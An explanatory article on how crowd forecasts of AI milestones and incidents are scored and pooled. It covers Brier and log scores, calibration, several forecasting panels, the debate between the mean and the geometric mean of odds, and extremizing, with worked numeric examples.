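# Pooling crowd forecasts of AI milestones and incidents without a prediction market

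## What a crowd forecast is and how it is scored

A crowd forecast combines many people's separate forecasts of the same question. The method can work because some people guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel. The middle forecast in a large group is usually closer to the truth than most of the individual forecasts. Researchers first tried the method at scale on elections, wars and economic figures, and later on artificial intelligence, where there is little history to extrapolate from and experts often disagree.

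Two kinds of AI question are common. A milestone question is about whether, when or to what extent AI will reach a stated capability, such as a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems). An incident question is about whether, or how often, a stated kind of harm or safety failure involving AI will occur. For both kinds, the organisers collect many answers and combine them into one, called the aggregate or pooled forecast.

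### One question from wording to score

The AI Digest, an online publication about AI trends, invited the public to forecast AI progress during 2025. One question used a framework that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had published in 2023 for grading the danger from its models in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI's grade for cybersecurity was low, and the survey asked how likely it was to rise to medium. The settlement rule (the rule that fixes beforehand what counts as a yes) relied on a grade that OpenAI itself would publish. This made the question easy to settle but narrower than it looks, since forecasters had to predict OpenAI's grading as well as the models' hacking skill.

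The survey had 421 participants. Most came through the AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that analysed the results with the organisers. Nearly three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The crowd had a strong common view of AI, and pooling forecasts does not remove a leaning that most members share.

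Each person who answered gave a probability. The pooled answer was the median, 60%, with half of the answers above it and half below. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project's invitation to the survey's next edition, describes the same method for every question. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project decided how the questions settled and chose the scoring method, so he left himself off the leaderboard.

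OpenAI raised the grade, so the outcome was yes. The Brier score squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, so the pooled 60% forecast scores (1 − 0.60)² = 0.16, where lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same forecast scores ln 0.60 = −0.51, where closer to zero is better. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 and −0.69. The crowd therefore did somewhat better than a 50% forecast on this question, but little more can be concluded from one question.

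Some questions are never scored. The same survey asked whether OpenAI's grade for persuasion would rise from medium to high, but OpenAI then dropped persuasion from its framework, so there was no outcome to score against. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, removed a question about AI tutoring in American schools from their analysis because its wording had led forecasters to read it in opposite ways.

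### Yes-or-no, date and quantity questions

The hacking question was a yes-or-no question, so a forecast for it is a single probability. For a quantity question, forecasters estimate a number. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel for the highest percentage that any AI model would have achieved on FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems, by the start of 2026, 2028 and 2031. Each panelist gave three figures per date: a median, a 25th percentile (the value that the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below) and a 75th percentile. Together, the three figures show how unsure the panelist is.

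Their settlement rule shows how much detail such a question needs. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, supplies the figure, and a staff member of the organising institute confirms it. Only the three original tiers of problems count, not the harder fourth tier. If Epoch AI's reports are not usable, the institute settles the question with at least three outside specialists in evaluating AI models. If someone alters the original problems, the institute commissions a new test on the unaltered versions. Without clauses like these, two forecasters could interpret the question differently, and their numbers would not reliably show whether they agreed about the future.

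A date question is about when an event will happen, such as the question in Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* about the year in which "High Level Machine Intelligence" will exist, meaning AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. No one can score an answer to that question until such AI exists or the forecast year has passed, and by then the forecast is of little use. Organisers therefore often turn a date question into several yes-or-no questions with deadlines. Murphy and colleagues, for example, asked for the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by each of several dates.

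### Polls and markets

All of these are prediction polls, in which members state their forecasts directly and an organiser usually scores them for accuracy. In a prediction market, people instead buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 60 cents, observers read the price as a 60% probability.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) covers the two usual market designs. In a continuous double auction, traders post offers to buy and sell and deal with one another. Under a logarithmic market scoring rule, an automated dealer always quotes a price and adjusts it by a fixed formula after each trade. Atanasov, Witkowski and Mellers (2024) compare markets of the second type with polls of forecasters working in teams.

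A market price is already an aggregate, and traders who put in more money move it further. With a poll, the organiser has to choose a formula for combining the individual forecasts. Traders gain by spotting a wrong price, whereas poll members can score well while agreeing with everybody else. Poll answers also become outdated unless forecasters return to update them.

### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Some authors add the squares for the event and its absence. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the scoringrules software package, notes that this doubles the score. A forecast of 50% then scores 0.5 instead of 0.25, so Brier scores from two publications are comparable only when both use the same scale.

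The log score for a forecast of probability p is ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it did not. The best possible score is 0, and there is no lower limit, so somebody who gives 0% to an event that then happens scores minus infinity. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, avoids this by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a counterexample that rewards exaggeration, in which the score is the probability that the forecaster put on the correct outcome. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 on average under this rule, while an answer of 5% earns 0.80.

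A little algebra shows why the Brier score does not. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot change the second term. The first term penalizes the gap between report and belief, and it is zero only when p = q. With the log score, the expected value is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is also highest at p = q.

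Forecasts of quantities need different scoring rules. Murphy and colleagues score percentiles by how far they fall from the actual value. At the 25th percentile, the penalty per point is three times as large for an overestimate as for an underestimate, and at the 75th the ratio is reversed. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting the percentiles they actually believe. Metaculus asks for a full probability curve and scores it by the logarithm of its height at the actual value.

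Properness also depends on how scores turn into rewards. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, 2021) explains that forecasters who are paid their proper score do best by reporting what they believe. Contests often pay the leaders instead, and Murphy and colleagues warn that large prizes for top performers can encourage more extreme forecasts, because a cautious and honest forecaster seldom comes first. Metaculus divides tournament money in proportion to the square of each person's total score, and calls the result "essentially proper" only where a tournament has enough independent questions.

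A question with a deadline, such as whether AI will pass some test before 2030, can settle as yes early but as no only at the end. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of the question. If it stopped the average at an early yes, people could gain by starting near 100% and lowering their forecasts later. It therefore counts the days left after an early settlement as zeros, so even a correct forecaster sometimes gets a small score.

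### What the two rules do with unlikely events

Many questions about AI incidents concern events that are unlikely to happen in the period asked about. For example, one forecaster might give such an event a 2% chance and another might give it 10%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.960 | −3.91 | 0.0004 | −0.02 |
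| 10% | 0.810 | −2.30 | 0.01 | −0.11 |

Each time the event doesn't happen, the 2% forecaster scores slightly better under both rules. When it does happen, the 10% forecaster gains much more than that small difference. Both then score badly on the Brier rule, and their scores differ by only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though one probability was five times the other.

Over many questions, the log score penalizes forecasts that are too low more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose 100 such events each have a true chance of 10%, and ten of them happen. A forecaster who said 10% throughout averages 0.090 on Brier, and one who said 2% averages 0.096, about 7% worse. Their average log scores are −0.33 and −0.41, so the second forecaster is roughly a quarter worse. The difference between the two scoring rules is larger at lower probabilities. If an event happens, forecasts of 2% and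 0.1% differ by only 0.04 on Brier, but their log scores are −3.91 and −6.91.

Metaculus chose the log score because it is sensitive to differences between extreme probabilities, and Metaculus wants to forecast consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. But if an event given a 0.1% chance happens, the penalty is as large as the total for about 65 correct forecasts made with 90% confidence, so a ranking by log score can depend on one or two surprises. The Brier score is steadier, but it barely penalizes a forecaster who rounds every small risk down to zero.

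### Calibration and discrimination

An average score mixes two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 30% of the events that a forecaster gives 30% should happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. Statisticians often call discrimination "resolution". *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) also uses that term in its instructions to language models, which present the two skills as the key components of the Brier score. The term is confusing here because forecasting sites also use it to mean settling a question.

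Three people forecast the same ten questions, three of which settle as yes. Anna says 30% every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish the questions that settle as yes from the rest, and her average Brier score is 0.21. Ben says 60% on five questions, three of which settle as yes, and 0% on the other five, none of which does. He is just as well calibrated but also discriminates between the questions, so his score is 0.12. Carla sorts the questions as Ben does but says 90% and 30% where he says 60% and 0%. She discriminates as well as he does but is poorly calibrated, and she scores 0.21, the same as Anna.

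The average Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the question set. The uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of questions that settled as yes, and here it is 0.21. Discrimination lowers Ben's and Carla's scores by 0.09 each, but Carla's calibration error adds 0.09 back to hers. Her problem is easier to fix than Anna's, because anyone who noticed the pattern could shift Carla's forecasts down, while no adjustment to Anna's identical forecasts would tell the questions apart. But it takes many settled questions to notice the pattern. With only ten, a forecaster who says 30% and sees five events happen may just have been unlucky.

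### The crowds

Six crowds supply most of the forecasts and evidence on AI questions. They differ in who answers and in what an accurate answer earns.

Anyone who registers can forecast on Metaculus, which scores every forecast with rules based on the log score. Some of its tournaments pay prizes, and for some projects it recruits "Pro" forecasters with strong records on the site.

In 2011, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year forecasting tournament on geopolitical and economic questions. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited a crowd of online volunteers for it, known as the Good Judgment Project (*Asking Better Questions*, 2023). The project scored its volunteers for accuracy and called the top 2% superforecasters, a name now also used for people identified in a similar way in later tournaments.

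The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 and brought superforecasters together with specialists in nuclear, biological and AI risk. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that many of the tournament's questions will not resolve for decades, so the organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, tried paying bonuses for persuasive written reasons and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts.

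The same institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025, with a new survey about every month. Its first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts (computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists), 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. For a full year of surveys, experts receive $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy.

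The AI Digest's yearly survey is open to anyone and ranks the forecasters on a public leaderboard after the year ends.

The last forecasts come from surveys that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It questioned researchers who had published at leading machine-learning venues, and 2,778 of them answered in 2023. Murphy and colleagues point out that these surveys paid respondents the same whether or not their forecasts proved accurate. Each survey also mainly recorded opinion at a single time, whereas LEAP questions the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that questioning the same people again may help to separate real changes of mind from noise.

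## Combining probabilities for yes-or-no questions

Suppose five people give an event probabilities of 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 60%, and an organiser pools them by taking the mean, 21.4%. If the event does not happen, the mean gets a Brier score of 0.046, while the five people's scores average 0.093. If it does happen, the mean scores 0.618 and the five average 0.665. In both cases, the mean's score is lower, and therefore better, by 0.047.

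The same would hold for any five answers that are not all equal. With m for the mean forecast and o for the outcome,

average of (pᵢ − o)² = (m − o)² + average of (pᵢ − m)².

The left side is the forecasters' average Brier score, and the first term on the right is the Brier score of their mean forecast. The last term measures how widely the forecasts spread around the mean. It cannot be negative and does not depend on the outcome. The mean therefore never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and its advantage grows with their disagreement.

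This result only compares the mean with a forecaster picked at random, so the best forecaster can still do better. For example, the person who said 2% scores 0.0004 if the event does not happen. If all five people give the same wrong answer, the spread is zero and pooling does not improve the score.

### Shared error

Think of each forecast as the probability that all the available evidence would support, plus an error. Suppose the errors average zero, each has variance s², and any two people's errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors is then ns² + n(n − 1)rs², and dividing by n² gives

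variance of the mean's error = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

If the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the variance with ten people is a tenth of one person's. If r = 0.3, the variance is 0.37 s² with ten people and 0.307 s² with a hundred, and it never falls below 0.30 s² no matter how many people you add. An unlimited crowd with r = 0.3 is about as accurate as three or four people with unrelated errors.

The correlation of 0.3 is only an illustration, but people who forecast AI have many reasons to make the same mistakes. They read the same company announcements and benchmark charts, and often the same few essays about where AI is heading. If the errors of the 421 people in the AI Digest survey had a correlation of 0.3, going from 10 forecasters to all 421 would have reduced the variance only from 0.37 s² to 0.30 s². Adding ten forecasters from a different background could improve the pooled forecast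 more than adding several hundred who read the same newsletter.

The formula also assumes that errors average zero across the crowd. If everyone leans the same way by an amount b, the expected squared error is larger by b², no matter how many people are added. *The BIN Model of Forecasting* (Satopää et al.) divides forecasting errors into three parts: bias, a systematic lean; partial information, what a forecaster lacks compared with someone who knows everything relevant; and noise, variation unrelated to the outcome. Averaging removes noise if one person's noise is unrelated to another's, but it doesn't reduce a shared bias or supply information that nobody in the group has.

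### The formulas

There are four common ways to pool n probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ.

- The mean is their sum divided by n.
- The median is the middle value when the answers are in order, or halfway between the two middle values if n is even.
- The trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and k highest answers and takes the mean of the remaining n − 2k.
- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, p/(1 − p). Multiplying the n odds together and taking the nth root gives the pooled odds G, and the pooled probability is G/(1 + G).

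For the five people above, the odds are 0.020, 0.053, 0.111, 0.429 and 1.5. Their product is 0.0000767 and its fifth root is 0.150, so the pooled probability is 0.150/1.150, or 13.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same result, which is why many authors call this method "averaging log odds".

The last column of the table shows what happens if the lowest forecaster says 0.01% instead of 2%.

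| Pool | Answers of 2, 5, 10, 30 and 60% | Lowest answer 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21.4% | 21.0% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Trimmed mean (one answer off each end) | 15% | 15% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 13.1% | 4.9% |

The mean is highest because the 60% answer contributes 12 of its 21.4 points. The low answers have more influence on the geometric mean of odds, because odds of 0.020 are less than a fifth of odds of 0.111. When all the answers lie between 10% and 90%, the two methods usually differ by no more than three percentage points. With answers as extreme as 1% and 99%, the gap can exceed ten points.

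### The debate over the geometric mean

Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, started a long online debate by recommending the geometric mean of odds as the default. One of his arguments is that the arithmetic mean of probabilities gives too little weight to extreme forecasts from well-informed people. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider gives it 0.1%. The geometric mean of odds, converted back to a probability, is 1.04%, and it falls to 0.33% if the insider says 0.01% instead. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases.

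One critic answered that an organiser who knows which person is the insider should not treat the two alike. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post that argues for the mean, disputes that extreme numbers must come from stronger evidence. Suppose two people forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 flips of a coin. One treats all sequences as equally likely and gives a particular one a chance of about one in a million, while the other gives that sequence 10%. The second person's number looks more moderate, but that person is the one claiming special knowledge of the coin.

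A single careless answer can also distort the geometric mean much more than the mean, which one person out of n can move by at most 100/n percentage points. In the table, the careless answer cuts the pooled forecast from 13.1% to 4.9%, and an answer of exactly 0% would make it 0% whatever the others say. Limiting the answers forecasters can enter reduces the problem. With Metaculus's 0.1% minimum, the careless answer could lower the pooled forecast only to 7.6%.

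Two examples in the discussion under *Average probabilities, not log odds* show why this can't be settled from the numbers alone. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth foolishly says one in ten. The mean is about 1%, which makes the ticket look like a bargain. In the other, ten people estimate the chance that within a year you will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine treat the sequence as random and give a tiny probability. The tenth has looked it up, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. The probabilities are the same as in the lottery example, but here the highest one is the best informed.

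Sevilla's theoretical argument is about how the pool responds to news. Suppose all five people in the example agree that some news doubles the odds. The geometric mean of odds rises from 13.1% to 23.1%, whether the organiser updates the old pool or pools the updated forecasts. With the mean, the order matters. Updating the old mean gives 35.3%, but averaging the updated forecasts gives 30.6%. Statisticians call the geometric mean's consistency external Bayesianity, because the group as a whole then follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

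Defenders of the mean reply that the news should also change how much weight each person gets. People who thought the event likely had more reason to expect news of this kind, so they should get more weight when it arrives. If the organiser reweights the five people by how strongly each expected the news, the mean of their updated forecasts becomes 35.3%, which removes the discrepancy. The geometric mean with equal weights does not use this information. However, organisers rarely know how strongly each forecaster expected a piece of news, so the reweighting is hard to apply in practice.

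The geometric mean of odds can also give probabilities that don't add up to 100% when exactly one of several events must happen. Suppose one of three companies will have the top model on a benchmark at the end of the year, and three experts each give 50% to a different company and 25% to each of the other two. A method that treats all experts alike and all companies alike should give each company a third. The mean does this, but the geometric mean of odds gives each company 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The median does worse, giving each company 25%, for a total of 75%.

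An organiser can rescale the three numbers so that they add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects that the forecast for A then depends on whether anybody asked about B and C, although asking about them provides no evidence about A. This objection hardly matters for a single question, but it is a good reason to use the mean for a set of answers whose probabilities must add up to 100%.

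The mean is also the right choice if exactly one forecaster or model is correct and nobody knows which. Suppose one model assumes that AI progress will continue at its present rate and gives a milestone a 60% probability, while another assumes that progress will stall and gives it 2%. If exactly one assumption is true and both are equally likely, the milestone's probability is the mean of the two, 31%. Sevilla agrees and recommends the mean in this case.

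The choice of pooling method can also change decisions. Suppose one option is certain to be worth 10, and another is worth 500 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If two forecasters give the event probabilities of 10% and 0.1%, the second option is worth about 25 using the arithmetic mean and about 5 using the geometric mean, so the two methods lead to opposite choices. If each forecaster is equally likely to be the one who is right, 25 is the correct figure.

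Most forecasters see overlapping parts of the same evidence, rather than being rival models of which only one can be right. One participant in the discussion simulated this with experts who watch the same evidence build up over time and report at random moments. Those who report later know more, and their answers tend to be more extreme. In this simulation, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities over a wide range of settings. The setup is closer than rival models to how people forecast an AI benchmark during a year, since those who have looked at the newest results usually know more than those who haven't.

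Each average also corresponds to one of the two scoring rules. In the example, the mean's Brier score is better than the five people's average by 0.047, whatever the outcome. The geometric mean of odds has the same property under the log score, with a margin of 0.15. The log score is sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%, so someone who cares about that difference has a reason to pool with odds.

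### Medians and trimming

The median avoids much of this dispute. It is the same whether the organiser works with probabilities or odds, and a single extreme answer, such as 0% or 99%, can't move it far. But it doesn't reflect how far the other answers lie from the middle. In the example, it would stay at 10% even if the top two forecasters both said 95%. It can also jump when a crowd splits into two camps. If the middle forecaster changes from 10% to 30%, the median triples, while the mean rises only from 21.4% to 25.4%.

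Trimming is a compromise. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records on public forecasting sites, used it for questions about AI risk. In 2022 Eli Lifland, one of the group's founders, collected answers from eleven members. For each question he removed the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the other nine answers' odds. One question was how likely it is that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend will take over by 2100, assuming that no earlier catastrophe prevents anyone from building such systems. The answers ran from 3% to 91.5%, and the pooled forecast was 25%.

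The two ends of the range are the answers that Lifland removed, so we can calculate that the pool would have been about 27% without trimming. On the chance of an existential catastrophe if transformative AI arrives by 2070, the trimmed pool was 38% and the untrimmed one would have been about 42%. Trimming made little difference, even with answers as far apart as 4% and 98%, because the extreme answers largely cancelled out.

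The choice of forecasters mattered more. Lifland also gave a separate pooled forecast for the five members who had not been heavily involved in effective altruism before they joined Samotsvety. Many people in that movement regard AI as a grave danger. The five members' figure for an AI takeover was 14%, a little over half of the whole group's. If he trimmed this smaller group in the same way, the figure rests on three answers, so the gap could partly be chance. Still, no formula corrects for the choice of forecasters. Samotsvety's members had also discussed the same report on AI risk at weekly meetings, which makes shared errors more likely.

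### Why averages are too timid

Suppose two experts both start by giving an event a 50% probability. Each then finds a different piece of evidence against it and moves to 25%. The mean, median and geometric mean of odds all give 25%. But each piece of evidence divided the odds by three, from 1 to 1/3. Someone who knew both pieces would divide them by three twice, giving odds of 1/9, a probability of 10%. The example comes from *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which concedes that the mean is wrong here too.

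No average can produce 10%, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest answers. *Skew-Adjusted Extremization* (Powell, Satopää and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof that the mean of several forecasts is underconfident, and later work that extends this result to every pooling method that stays within the range of the individual answers.

Extremizing corrects for this by raising the pooled odds to a power a that is greater than 1:

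extremized probability = Gᵃ/(1 + Gᵃ).

In the example, G is 1/3, and a power of 2 gives odds of 1/9, which is the correct 10%. If n people all start from 50% and each holds a separate piece of evidence, the right power is n. The right power is 1 if they all hold the same evidence, because each additional forecast adds no information. Real crowds fall somewhere between these cases. A power of 1.5 lowers the five-person pool's odds from 0.150 to 0.058 and its forecast from 13.1% to 5.5%.

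Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add a separate reason that applies only to the mean. Near the ends of the probability scale, forecasters have more room to err in one direction than the other. If the evidence supports 95%, a forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low. Suppose two people misjudge the log odds by the same amount in opposite directions, and one says 99.3% while the other says 72%. Their mean is 86%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 95%. The median of a large group also avoids this problem.

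Their other reason is missing information, which affects all the pools. A sensible forecaster who knows only part of the evidence moves towards 50%, because the rest might point the other way. Each person's forecasts can be perfectly calibrated, but the pooled forecast is still too cautious because the group knows more than any one member. Baron and colleagues model this caution as multiplying the log odds by a number c below 1. Raising the odds to the power 1/c reverses the effect, so if people halve their log odds, the right power is 2.

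### Extremizing away from what?

The power formula always pushes forecasts away from 50%, which is correct only if people would have said 50% before looking at the evidence. If the two experts at 25% had instead started at 10%, each would have found evidence that tripled the odds of the event, and somebody with both pieces would say 50%. Raising the pooled odds to the power 2 moves the forecast in the wrong direction, from 25% down to 10%.

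This matters for AI because many questions concern rare events. If the five people in the running example started from a base rate of 5%, their pool of 13.1% means they found evidence for the event. Applying the power of 1.5 to the change from 5%, instead of the distance from 50%, raises the forecast to 20.3%, while the standard formula lowers it to 5.5%. The two results differ by a factor of almost four only because they assume different starting points.

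Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, show mathematically how much depends on the starting forecast. They score a pooling method by how much it reduces the expected squared error from that forecast, as a share of the reduction that someone with everyone's evidence would achieve. They then look for the method with the highest worst-case score, assuming that each extra piece of evidence tends to add less than the one before.

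With five experts, trusting one at random guarantees only 20% of the possible improvement, and taking the mean guarantees 33.6%. No method that uses only the experts' answers can guarantee more than 36.0%, which is only slightly better than the mean. If the organiser also knows the starting forecast, multiplying the mean's distance from that forecast by a fixed factor greater than 1 guarantees 41.2%. The factor approaches √3 (about 1.73) for large groups. It should not be used as an exponent on the odds, which is a different adjustment.

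Their assumption about evidence is essential. Suppose two experts each see a separate coin flip, and the event happens if the coins differ. Each expert alone can only forecast 50%. Together they know the answer for certain, but no formula can recover it from their two forecasts of 50%.

The best amount of extremizing also depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden find that it is best not to extremize at all when all the experts have seen the same evidence, while independent evidence calls for a lot of extremizing. The organiser usually cannot tell from the forecasts which situation applies, so any fixed factor is a compromise.

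*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) studies a formula that combines two experts' log odds. It compares the formula's expected squared error with that of somebody who knows everything about how the experts form their views. If the experts' evidence is independent once the underlying situation is fixed, the formula's error is higher by at most 0.0255, and no formula can guarantee a gap smaller than about 0.0234. Without any restriction on how the experts' evidence is related, the best possible guarantee is 0.25, which an organiser can get by ignoring the experts and always forecasting 50%. These are worst cases, so they reveal little about typical crowds, but they show that every pooling formula relies on some assumption about how people's evidence overlaps.

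### Tests on geopolitical questions

Most of the evidence for extremizing comes from forecasts of world politics. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events. Its formula combines log odds and has one adjustable number, which corrects for underconfidence in the individual forecasts. The formula did better than several widely used pooling methods. *Aggregating forecasts*, a set of notes on the method, reports that these included the mean and the median, and that the formula did better even though the real forecasts did not follow the statistical pattern it assumes.

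Turner et al. (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, compared different orders of correcting and averaging forecasts. The best of their simpler models corrected each person's forecasts first and then averaged the log odds. Its Brier score was 26.7% better than the plain mean's, and it did better on 86% of the questions.

Baron and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of how much extremizing a crowd needed. They studied 1,973 forecasters and 80 questions with two possible outcomes from the first year of the tournament the Good Judgment Project entered. Forecasters rated their own expertise on each question, and the researchers used these ratings to divide them into a more expert and a less expert half. They then found the power that gave the best Brier score for each half.

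| Forecasters and pool | Best power | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More expert, mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| More expert, median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert, mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert, median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The pattern fits both explanations. The median needed less correction than the mean, as expected if lopsided errors affect only the mean. Forecasts from people who thought they knew more also needed less correction. These powers apply to means and medians of probabilities. The geometric mean of odds is usually already more extreme than the mean, so anyone who starts from it should expect to need a smaller power.

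The gains are large, but they probably overstate what an organiser could have achieved at the time. The researchers chose each power on the same questions they used to score it. They also left out one question that seemed misleading and on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Extremizing makes the forecast worse on such questions. Fitting only one number to 80 questions is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The bigger doubt is whether the same power would suit another crowd.

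### Tests on Metaculus

Metaculus provides such a crowd, and the results there are much weaker. Someone who responded to Sevilla's argument applied the different pools to 847 settled yes-or-no questions from the site, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. The table gives the results with all forecasters weighted equally.

| Pool | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | −0.438 |
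| Median | 0.134 | −0.417 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | −0.409 |
| Geometric mean of odds, power 2.5 | 0.131 | −0.430 |

The geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median by modest margins under both rules, which supports Sevilla's recommendation for single questions. Giving newer forecasts more weight improved the Brier score of the plain mean from 0.138 to 0.122, a larger gain than from any change of formula.

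Extremizing with a power of 2.5 made almost no difference to the Brier score but clearly worsened the log score. A pooled forecast of 10% shows why, since the power turns it into 0.4%. If the event does not happen, the log score improves by only about 0.10. If it does happen, the log score falls from −2.30 to −5.50. It therefore takes more than thirty such events not happening to offset one that does.

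Sevilla then tried a power of 1.5 on recent questions, and this time the extremized pool scored best. His critic was unconvinced because, by the critic's reading of Metaculus's own measure, the crowd was about 22% underconfident before 2020 but only about 4% afterwards, so a power that corrects the old forecasts would be too strong for newer ones. Anyone who picks the power after seeing the outcomes will also always find one that improves the score, unless the crowd was perfectly calibrated. Sevilla warns in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* that the method adds a number that the analyst is free to choose.

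In a fairer test, the critic chose the power using earlier questions, the previous 100 each time, and applied it to later ones. Over roughly the last 200 questions, the extremized pool did slightly better than the median and the ordinary geometric mean of odds, but the differences were too small to matter.

One likely reason for the difference from the geopolitical tournament is that Metaculus forecasters can see one another's forecasts. Someone who looks at the community forecast before answering already has some of the others' information. Individual forecasts are then less cautious, and extremizing has less separate evidence to combine.

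### When extremizing does harm

Now suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that an AI model will reach some benchmark score by the end of the year, but the crowd gives the milestone 30% because it mistakenly believes progress is slowing. A power of 1.5 moves the pool to 22%, and a power of 2.5 moves it to 11%. If a model reaches the benchmark score, the crowd's Brier score worsens from 0.49 to 0.61 with the smaller power and to 0.80 with the larger one. The log score falls from −1.20 to −1.52 and −2.23, respectively.

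Extremizing works when people agree because each has found separate evidence, but here they agree because they share an opinion, and the formula makes the same adjustment in both cases. The harm is just as great if everybody overestimates how fast progress will be. If a crowd gives 70% to a milestone with a real chance of 30%, extremizing with a power of 1.5 raises the forecast to 78%.

Correcting a pooled forecast from 30% to 22% improves the expected Brier score only if events with a pooled forecast of 30% happen less than about 26% of the time. An organiser needs a record of settled questions from the same crowd to estimate that rate. Such a record is hard to interpret for AI questions, because one unexpectedly strong model can settle many benchmark questions in the same direction. Thirty questions from a single year may therefore provide little more information about the crowd's calibration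 than a handful of unrelated ones.

The geopolitical results do not fill this gap because those forecasters answered questions on many unrelated subjects, so a mistaken view of one country would not have affected their other answers. For a crowd forecasting AI with few settled questions, the safer default is the geometric mean of odds, without then raising it to a power. It should be combined with a minimum allowed probability or some trimming of extreme answers to limit the effect of careless zeros.

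## Combining forecasts of dates and quantities

A curve answers a date question more fully than a single year because it also shows how sure the forecaster is. For each year, it gives the probability that the milestone will have happened by then. This curve, called a cumulative distribution function, never falls, and it crosses 50% at the forecaster's median year. For a quantity such as a benchmark score, the curve gives the probability that the result is at or below each value.

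### From three answers to a curve

Metaculus forecasters draw a whole probability curve, but survey respondents usually give only a few points on it. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, half the respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points. The gamma distribution is a family of curves with two adjustable numbers, one that sets the shape and one that stretches the curve along the time axis.

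A respondent might give a milestone a 10% chance of happening within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years gives 10%, 50% and 88% at those points. It also gives probabilities for years the respondent did not estimate, such as 24% within 10 years.

A curve with two adjustable parameters cannot match every set of three points. AI Impacts chose the curve with the smallest squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the resulting curve often matches two of a person's points and misses the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. The squared difference is small, but the fitted odds are hundreds of times higher than the stated ones. Adamczewski informally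 estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

Adamczewski tried a fitting rule based on the log score, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and then a more flexible family of curves that passes through all three points. Neither changed the pooled curve much, and the choice of pooling method had a far larger effect.

### Averaging curves and averaging years

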